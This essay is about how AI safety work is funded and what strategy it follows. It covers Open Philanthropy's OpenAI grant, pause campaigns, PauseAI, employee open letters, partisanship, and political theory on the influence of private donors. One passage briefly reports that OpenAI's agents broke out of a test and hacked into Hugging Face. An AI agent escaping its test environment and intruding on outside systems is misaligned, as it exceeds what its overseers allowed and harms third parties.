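Moskovitz defended the grant in comments under *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%", which is hardly in dispute, since OpenAI had opened in 2015. More importantly, he claimed that OpenAI would otherwise have raised its next round of funding a little before 2019, or that its first donors would have given more. He thought Karnofsky had made room for safety concerns on the board, but admitted that it is hard to show what any one director changed.

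A critic replied that nobody could count on OpenAI's experiments succeeding in time to attract the next investor. He or she compared the research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an extremely impressive model. In this analogy, the $30 million paid for 30 draws, and their value depends on how many draws OpenAI could have afforded without that money.

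| OpenAI's other money | Chance of at least one success without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 26% |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% |
| $1 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but the company later said that Elon Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors just over $90 million. If the other donors' total includes Open Philanthropy's grant, the middle row is closest to the truth, and the grant made a noticeable difference on the critic's assumptions. Moskovitz rejected those assumptions. He had been a director of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, and had seen investors put in money after much smaller signs of progress than a breakthrough.

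Other critics object more to the endorsement than to the money. When the movement's largest funder became OpenAI's partner, safety-minded researchers had a reason to take jobs there, and their labour over several years may have been worth far more than $30 million. Some worked on safety, some made the models more capable, and many did both.

### How safety work can speed up AI

Campos and Schiff report that grantmakers call this problem "capabilities externalities". It is older than OpenAI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was trying to prevent a dangerous AI, introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their first investor. Christiano, who wanted to make AI systems do what people intend, later helped invent a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method also turned a clumsy text predictor into ChatGPT,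 whose success drew a lot of money into the AI race.

Someone else would probably have found both the investor and the method before long, but a few years' delay would still have been valuable to people who think safety research needs more time. Grants to a company, or for training engineers whom companies then hire, can easily speed up the technology, while grants for an audit or a draft law are much less likely to.

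### From the pause letter to the staff letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it. No company stopped, and Musk founded an AI company that year. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It attracted much more influential signatories than the pause letter, including the heads of the leading AI companies, partly because it did not call for any specific action.

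PauseAI, which also began in 2023, has held street protests to demand a pause. According to *AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore*, its American branch protests to answer people who reasonably wonder how AI can be so dangerous if nobody is marching against it, to attract reporters, and to widen the range of policies that politicians consider respectable. The branch also teaches people to write to their legislators, and did so while California was considering SB 1047.

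AI safety protests have drawn small crowds. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes a demonstration of 300 people in London as the largest AI safety protest up to then. A protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The next month someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but a campaign that tells people everyone may die has to expect a few of them to conclude that violence is justified.

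Interest in volunteering for PauseAI grew quickly after alarming news about AI. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, and in September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pull the plug*, a newspaper report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, says that PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the hacking and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Organisers then had to cope with a recent, acrimonious split between PauseAI's global and American organisations, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

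An influential appeal in 2026 came from inside the AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, carried the names of 1,171 employees, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. It says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, two non-profits supported the statement. One was Encode, which had co-sponsored California's AI bills.

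The signatories were asking for the ability to slow down later. The blogger Zvi observes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could therefore sign without agreeing that a pause was due or that extinction was likely. Anthropic welcomed the statement, and OpenAI agreed that the world might one day need to slow AI development. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

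The letter complicates the debate about strategy. It shows that many people at the companies share the movement's fears, as the inside strategy intended. But these people, including some of the most senior in the industry, said publicly that they could not solve the problem from their positions.

### Who pays for the campaigns

Large funders mostly kept away from grassroots groups. In a November 2026 survey of these groups, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) calls them very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety and says they need money within weeks. Gates used to run such a group, and most of the groups described themselves for the survey, but PauseAI's finances support the complaint. Earlier in the year it had only enough money to last until October, while Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion.

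Funders had several reasons. Private foundations cannot pay for lobbying, and many people in the movement thought a mass campaign would lower its standards and make AI a party issue. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, believes that funders were also protecting their influence with the companies. Campos and Schiff make a similar but milder point, that close ties to AI leaders may limit what the movement's core organisations can fund. Reputation probably mattered too. Moskovitz has written that some grants hurt the movement's image as well as him, and that he would like more funders to share that burden. His example was research on whether AI systems have minds, but a donor who worries about that is unlikely to be comfortable with street protests.

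In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore complains bitterly that effective altruists refused to come to her protests and then cited the low turnout as an argument against a pause. Her complaint is fair, because a protest with little funding or attendance cannot show what a well-funded one would achieve.

Much of the traceable money comes from people who earned it in technology. Pull the Plug, a British group of about 300 that disrupts industry events, has an anonymous backer who works in AI. ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, has one publicly named funder, according to Ji (2026) in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*. That funder is Jaan Tallinn, the investor who led Anthropic's first large funding round. Ji is hostile to ControlAI and has had to correct the article's headline, because ControlAI wrote a British bill but only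 advised on the American one.

Irreplaceable, which veterans of the climate movement launched in August 2026, planned walkouts at more than 100 American colleges and offered organisers $2,000 a week. It has not named its donors. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, and quotes a sceptic who calls it astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign posing as a spontaneous one. Paying organisers is normal in politics, including in trade unions, so the sceptics' best argument is Irreplaceable's secrecy about who pays them.

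### What other movements suggest

Campos and Schiff argue that the climate and animal-welfare movements treated their causes as social problems from early on, so ordinary people could join by protesting or changing what they bought. In their account, AI safety began as a technical problem for experts, which left it dependent on a few rich donors and without a "radical flank", the militant wing whose demands can make moderates look reasonable to a company or a minister. They acknowledge that researchers still dispute this effect and that radicals sometimes damage their own side.

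Their best example is Henry Spira, an animal campaigner who ran damaging advertisements against companies such as Revlon while talking to their employees about what they could change. He got results with very little money. His success supports the case for well-aimed pressure and skilled negotiation, but it does not show that a movement needs millions of supporters. The climate comparison is also less encouraging than it looks. The first Earth Day, in 1970, brought out an estimated 20 million Americans, yet the main American climate bill of 2009 never reached a vote in the Senate.

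Public opinion has changed since Campos and Schiff described AI risk as a subject few people thought about. In September 2026 the pollster David Shor, quoted in Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job losses. In another poll, nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. NBC's exit poll in November was consistent with these results.

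People can agree with a pollster without treating the issue as a priority, however. Shor's voters ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime, and even that ranking followed a week in which AI's importance to them had risen as much as in the whole previous year. They also don't all have extinction in mind. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, which people oppose for many reasons unrelated to rogue AI. The movement has organised very little of the public that now sympathises with it.

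The movement has started to find allies. Campos and Schiff thought it had failed to work with its most natural partners, the researchers who study AI's present harms. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, has a wider range of supporters than anything the movement produced in 2023. They include PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, but also the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. These groups would presumably disagree about what to do after a pause.

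### Could AI safety become a partisan cause?

So far, voters in both parties are worried. Shor found that large bipartisan majorities supported immediate government action, even after he reminded people of competition from China. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez counts both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon among the supporters of tighter limits. In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan have written a joint draft, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

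Politicians are polarizing over AI faster than voters. Donald Trump said in September that AI companies should police themselves. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Zvi reports that the lawmakers now rushing to meet AI safety experts are mainly Democrats, and dozens of Democrats won in November after campaigning against the technology industry.

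But Democrats are divided. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 worth of help from the industry's super PAC, says he has concerns about AI but stresses American competitiveness. Divisions within each party make it easier to build a majority with members of both.

Support from both parties matters because a federal law generally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and before 2029 it also needs either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. A campaign that excites only one party can win state laws and House seats, but it cannot pass a federal law. Public campaigners therefore face a difficult choice, because the angriest supporters are often the easiest to recruit and the most likely to put off the other party.

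### Which facts would favour each approach

The case for working through AI companies would look stronger if a company held back a valuable model because its own staff or directors insisted, even as competitors released theirs. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, and Altman admitted that the incident had shaken him, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But it took an accident to persuade him, although insiders had been warning of such accidents for years. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to admit independent evaluators. However, 80,000 Hours (2026) complained during the autumn that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on monitoring its models and that companies were adding clauses to stop staff from speaking out.

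The case for quiet persuasion would be much stronger if Congress passed something like the Trahan–Obernolte draft with votes from both parties while most voters still considered AI a low priority. It would be weaker if the draft failed and legislators began to act only after their constituents started calling. The speed of the technology also matters, because Rodriguez thinks 2027 could be the last year in which outsiders can change much, and few complicated bills become law that quickly.

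Short timelines are a problem for public campaigns too, since movements usually take years to build. PauseAI replies that a sudden crisis can change politics overnight, but only if an organisation already exists to make use of it. It is unclear whether people will stay involved after the alarming news fades. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has promised to march on Washington once 100,000 people have signed up to join, more than 300 times the number who marched in London.

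## Should private donors have this much influence over public decisions?

A small number of donors largely determine, by choosing what to fund, whether the movement works through companies, officials or street campaigns. People who dislike the choices of donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Jaan Tallinn cannot vote them out. Political theorists have long debated this kind of influence, mostly in relation to schools and poverty. Whether donors should have it is a harder question when they want to affect decisions about everyone's survival and several of them have owned large stakes in AI companies.

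### How gifts become political power

In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, the political scientist Rob Reich calls foundations "institutional oddities" because they answer to almost nobody, can follow a donor's wishes forever and receive generous tax subsidies. He developed the argument in his book *Just Giving* (2018).

One reply is that rich people need nobody's permission to buy yachts, so they should not need it to fund think tanks. Reich answers that the public does not subsidise yachts. When a donor deducts a gift, the treasury collects less, and other taxpayers help to pay for a cause they did not choose. This answer works poorly for the most political gifts, because donors to super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups get no deduction. Anyone who objects to those gifts needs a reason that does not depend on tax.

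In an interview, Examining Ethics' *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), the Ohio State University political theorist accepts that donors often mean well and do real good. But she worries that they gain control over matters in which citizens should have an equal say. The Gates Foundation, for example, once offered to help American states apply for federal education money if they adopted its priorities for schools. The donor's preferences influenced public policy much as a campaign contribution might, even though nobody took a bribe and the officials wanted better schools.

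Saunders-Hastings also objects to paternalism, which she defines as trying to influence people for their own good in a way that treats their judgement as inferior. A donor can do this without forcing anyone to accept a gift. Some of the lawyers in John Bliss's study wanted to protect the public from extinction but feared that a mass movement would lower their standards of reasoning. Saunders-Hastings would have reason to worry about that attitude even if the lawyers were right about the risk.

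The philosopher Ted Lechterman (2022), in *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*, divides the objection in two. Donors privatise decisions that belong to the public, and they can turn unequal wealth into unequal political influence, even when they fund only debate. His examples of essential public goods include police protection and basic education, and he notes that hardly any theorist would now defend the ancient Athenian practice of funding military campaigns by donation. Protection from a catastrophe is surely an essential public good too.

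Lechterman accepts private help with essential goods but wants it to be temporary and to help governments take over. Much existential-risk philanthropy fits that description, since donors pay to train people for public jobs. But in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (2020), an earlier article on foreign aid, he warned that private projects can draw skilled people away from public agencies. He had poor countries in mind, but Britain's AI Security Institute lost staff to Resolution in the same way.

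### Does the case for foundations cover lobbying?

Reich also gives the best defence of foundations, which he calls the discovery argument. Companies need profits and politicians need votes, so neither will readily pay for an experiment that might take decades to succeed. A foundation can pay for one because it is unaccountable. Tuna made a similar point to Stanford PACS, saying that philanthropists can support "work that doesn't appeal to a wide audience".

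AI safety is a good example. Tuna and Moskovitz's grantmakers began funding it in 2015, when most voters had never heard of it and companies had little reason to pay for it. Reich thinks foundations can also serve future generations, who can't vote. One of his complaints is that foundations can carry out their donors' wishes forever, but Tuna and Moskovitz plan to spend their fortune instead of leaving such a foundation.

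But a discovery also has to pass a public test. In his 2013 reply to critics, *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* (Boston Review), Reich accepts policy advocacy if it produces new policies that citizens and officials come to approve. Published research passes this test fairly easily because other people can check it or ignore it. So does a public campaign for a bill. The donors behind SB 1047 did not control the process. California's governor vetoed the bill and later signed a much weaker law.

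Election spending is much harder to defend this way. In 2026 AI super PACs ran advertisements about drug companies and loyalty to Trump, often without mentioning AI. Voters cannot approve a policy that the advertiser has left out, and they could not learn who some of the donors were. Private lobbying falls in between, because officials can refuse a lobbyist's request but voters may never find out about it. Reich was defending foundations, which are not allowed to spend money on elections, so his argument does not extend to super PACs.

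In Boston Review's *Policy Advocates*, Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, offers a different defence of advocacy. He argues that foundations can stand up to companies with far more money, as they did over smoking. He admits that conservative foundations once paid for a long campaign that mostly helped business, and that no workable rule separates good advocacy from bad. His defence depends on which side foundations mostly take at present, a judgement he calls volatile.

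The fight over SB 1047 fits Brest's account, but the midterms fit it less well, because Anthropic paid for much of the opposition to other AI companies.

Reich was not worried about the size of foundations, because governments spend so much more. In 2013 the Gates Foundation gave away about $3 billion, while American public spending on schools exceeded $600 billion. In AI safety, however, Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, many times the £100 million that Britain set aside for its AI taskforce in 2023. A donor that outspends a government on a subject can decide which questions most of the experts study.

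Saunders-Hastings has suggested that governments fund discovery themselves, with citizens' juries or a lottery to choose the projects. Reich replied that politicians interfere with public grants, as when the US Senate voted to stop funding nearly all political science research. Political interference is a real danger and a reason to have private money as well as public money, but it does not justify leaving most of a field to one foundation.

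Saunders-Hastings and Lechterman also disagree about whether voters have already consented to donors' influence. Lechterman points out that Americans could have voted for a bigger state and did not, so a defender might say that they accept a large role for donors. In their exchange in *Critical Dialogue*, Saunders-Hastings replies that a national election cannot settle this, because people affected by particular gifts do object to them. Lechterman thinks donors who do a government's job take on some of its duties, including a duty to give the people affected a say and some oversight. This demand is more practical than asking donors to stop, but existential-risk funders usually rely on staff judgement and expert panels, which do not meet it.

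### Criticism from within the field

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge made a related complaint about their own field. Their paper, *Democratising Risk*, argued that a small and unrepresentative group had defined the field of existential risk around what they called the "techno-utopian approach". This combines the hope that technology will transform humanity with a utilitarian concern for total happiness and a strong form of longtermism.

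These beliefs can even affect the definition of existential risk. If humanity's "potential" means settling the galaxy, a small, peaceful society that chose to give up advanced technology would count as a catastrophe, even though plenty of people would be content to live in one. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the study of extinction from such ideals and to involve a much wider range of people in deciding which risks matter and what to do about them. They also warned that people who believe the whole future is at stake may accept dangerous remedies, such as mass surveillance.

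In a forum post about the paper, Cremer wrote that some colleagues had urged against publishing it. Some feared that criticizing the field's central ideas would cost the critics or their institutions money. She asked for more independent sources of funding, protection for whistleblowers, open records of how funders reach decisions, and more bottom-up control over where the money goes.

Two of the most important funders replied in the comments. Nick Beckstead, who soon launched the FTX Future Fund, said he would not hold the paper against Cremer, Kemp or their institutions. Holden Karnofsky agreed on behalf of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and said he was glad they had published. Other readers objected that few researchers held all the views Cremer and Kemp had combined, and that the paper offered little evidence that wider participation would improve judgements about technical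 dangers.

The funders' replies are to their credit, and Open Philanthropy later paid prizes to people who challenged its estimates of AI risk. But even researchers who don't expect retaliation can become cautious if they suspect that a grantmaker will favor work that shares the grantmaker's own assumptions. When most of the money comes from one source, a researcher who guesses wrong about what it will fund has few other funders to approach. The effect of this caution is hard to measure because nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write.

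### The collapse of FTX

Less than a year later, the field learned how much it could lose when a single donor failed. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had committed about $132 million by the end of June. Its staff resigned on 10 November, saying that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing his customers' money.

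Some grantees had hired staff or left jobs expecting grants that never arrived. Others had received their grants but could not safely spend them, because a bankrupt company's managers can sometimes reclaim its earlier gifts to repay the people it owes. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) reports that a sale of the shares raised $884 million towards repaying FTX's customers.

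Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply but paused most new commitments to existential-risk work while it decided how much more selective to be. As the remaining large donor, it now had to choose which of the failed donor's projects would survive. The collapse therefore left the field more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna.

### Many judges, few fortunes

The Future Fund had already tried a popular remedy for concentrated power. Its regranting programme gave more than 100 people their own budgets and let them fund projects with little interference. A regrantor could support a friend of a friend whom the central staff would never have met. Manifund, a small non-profit, has since run a similar programme for AI safety. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a panel of evaluators, so one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get an unusual project some money.

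These methods give more people a say in judging grants but leave the wealth with the donors. When FTX failed, the regrantors lost their budgets. Tallinn still makes the final decision on grants from his money, and his fund supplied only about 6% of total AI safety funding for 2025.

The number of funders alone is a poor guide to how concentrated the funding is. By the best available estimates for 2025, funding from eleven funders was as concentrated as if it had come from about two of equal size. This figure is a standard measure of concentration, calculated by dividing 1 by the sum of the funders' squared shares of the total. It rises to about 2.7 in forecasts for 2026, because Longview Philanthropy is growing and the OpenAI Foundation has entered the field. Some money appears twice in these totals, so the true numbers could differ a little.

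In October 2025 Coefficient Giving acknowledged its "concentrated share" of the funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. It is also inviting those donors into its pooled funds. Their contributions would make it less dependent on Moskovitz, but its staff would then advise on even more of the field's money.

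Saunders-Hastings's more modest proposal is to allow tax deductions only for gifts without conditions. Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, which let the think tank's chief executive decide how to spend them, would probably have qualified. A donor could still choose to fund a leader who shared his views, so the proposal would limit donors' control over how gifts are spent much more than their influence over who receives them.

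Lechterman would go further and give every citizen a voucher of the same value to spend on non-profits. Anyone who wanted to give more would have to buy extra vouchers at a rising price, and groups that try to influence public debate could accept only vouchers. Suppose each extra voucher is worth $100 to a charity, and the first costs $100, the second $200 and so on. A donor who spent $1 million would get 140 vouchers, worth $14,000. A donor who spent $160 million would get vouchers worth less than $180,000.

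These prices are invented, but any steep scale would end large private funding of AI policy. It would also hurt unfamiliar causes. Hardly anyone would have spent a voucher on AI safety in 2015, and Lechterman himself values philanthropy partly because it lets minorities support what most voters ignore.

### Donors with stakes in AI companies

According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares to a charity in 2025. He gave up any personal profit, but the charity still gains when Anthropic's value rises. People who want that money to do good therefore have a reason to want the company to succeed. Selling the shares would remove that reason, but the charity could miss out on large gains. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion by June.

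Coefficient Giving adopted a stricter rule for its own investments on 22 October 2026. When it invests charitable money in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, any resulting shares will go straight to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient Giving says it will keep no financial interest in such companies. The Against Malaria Foundation is a sensible choice because it distributes bed nets and has no role in AI policy.

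A small indirect interest remains, because Coefficient Giving already supports the same charity. It describes a $276 million grant to the charity, including $64 million from GiveWell, as its largest ever (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If the donated shares did well, Coefficient Giving could spend less on bed nets and more on something else, though this is a far weaker temptation than owning the shares. However, the rule applies only to new investments, so it does not affect Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic.

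Future gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff are a much bigger concern. Fortune (2026) reports that all seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that the company has filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Transformer valued the pledges at about $37.8 billion in total, assuming each founder owned 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion. With the same stakes, the pledges would be worth about $97 billion at the June valuation. The founders may own less by then, the share price could fall, and nobody can force them to keep their promises. They may also give much of the money to global health.

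Even a small part of that sum could pay for most of the organisations that judge AI companies. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of the policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" to the non-profits best placed to review it. A non-profit that relied on those donations might have to dismiss staff if Anthropic's share price fell, even if it owned no shares.

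Potential recipients have prepared for this differently. METR, which tests advanced models, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer found no published policy from the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on gifts from AI companies' employees. Even a strict policy might miss an employee's money if it arrives through a pooled fund.

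The influence may be unintentional. Donors who work in AI may sincerely prefer research that lets their companies continue safely, and see less value in campaigns to stop those companies. Holly Elmore of PauseAI already accuses Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests. AI employees who declined to support her group would face the same suspicion, and it would be more justified.

These gifts would be safer than Bankman-Fried's in one respect. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens and has written about the expected donations, told Transformer that recipients would not have to return money from legitimately earned shares, even if the AI boom ended. However, the new money could make the field less dependent on Moskovitz but more dependent on the industry it studies.

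### Other foundations enter the field

Humanity AI could be a more independent source of funding. Ten American grantmakers, including the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard foundations and the Omidyar Network, launched it in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. Most of these foundations' money was made long before the AI boom, although some came from technology companies.

Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the first grants from the Humanity AI partners' shared fund. The partners gave $500,000 each to ten organisations, including the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism. Another $10 million was for an open call. The grants concern workers' rights, schools, civil liberties and control over the technology industry, and none has preventing extinction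 as its stated purpose.

Humanity AI therefore widens the debate without doing much to reduce the concentration of money for existential risk. A researcher who lost Coefficient Giving's support for work on AI takeover would probably find little funding from Humanity AI. But legislators who hear from both funders' grantees will at least learn that experts disagree about which dangers to prioritize. Reich calls this benefit pluralism, and he values it less than discovery because the range of views still depends on what rich donors choose to fund. Ford's trustees are no more accountable to voters than Moskovitz is, so Ford's supporters would be inconsistent if they objected only to his influence.

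One Humanity AI grant comes closer to what Saunders-Hastings and Lechterman want. It gave $3 million to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society that will hold discussions in public libraries about how communities can influence the use of AI. The participants will have no power over companies, legislators or the donors' next round of grants.
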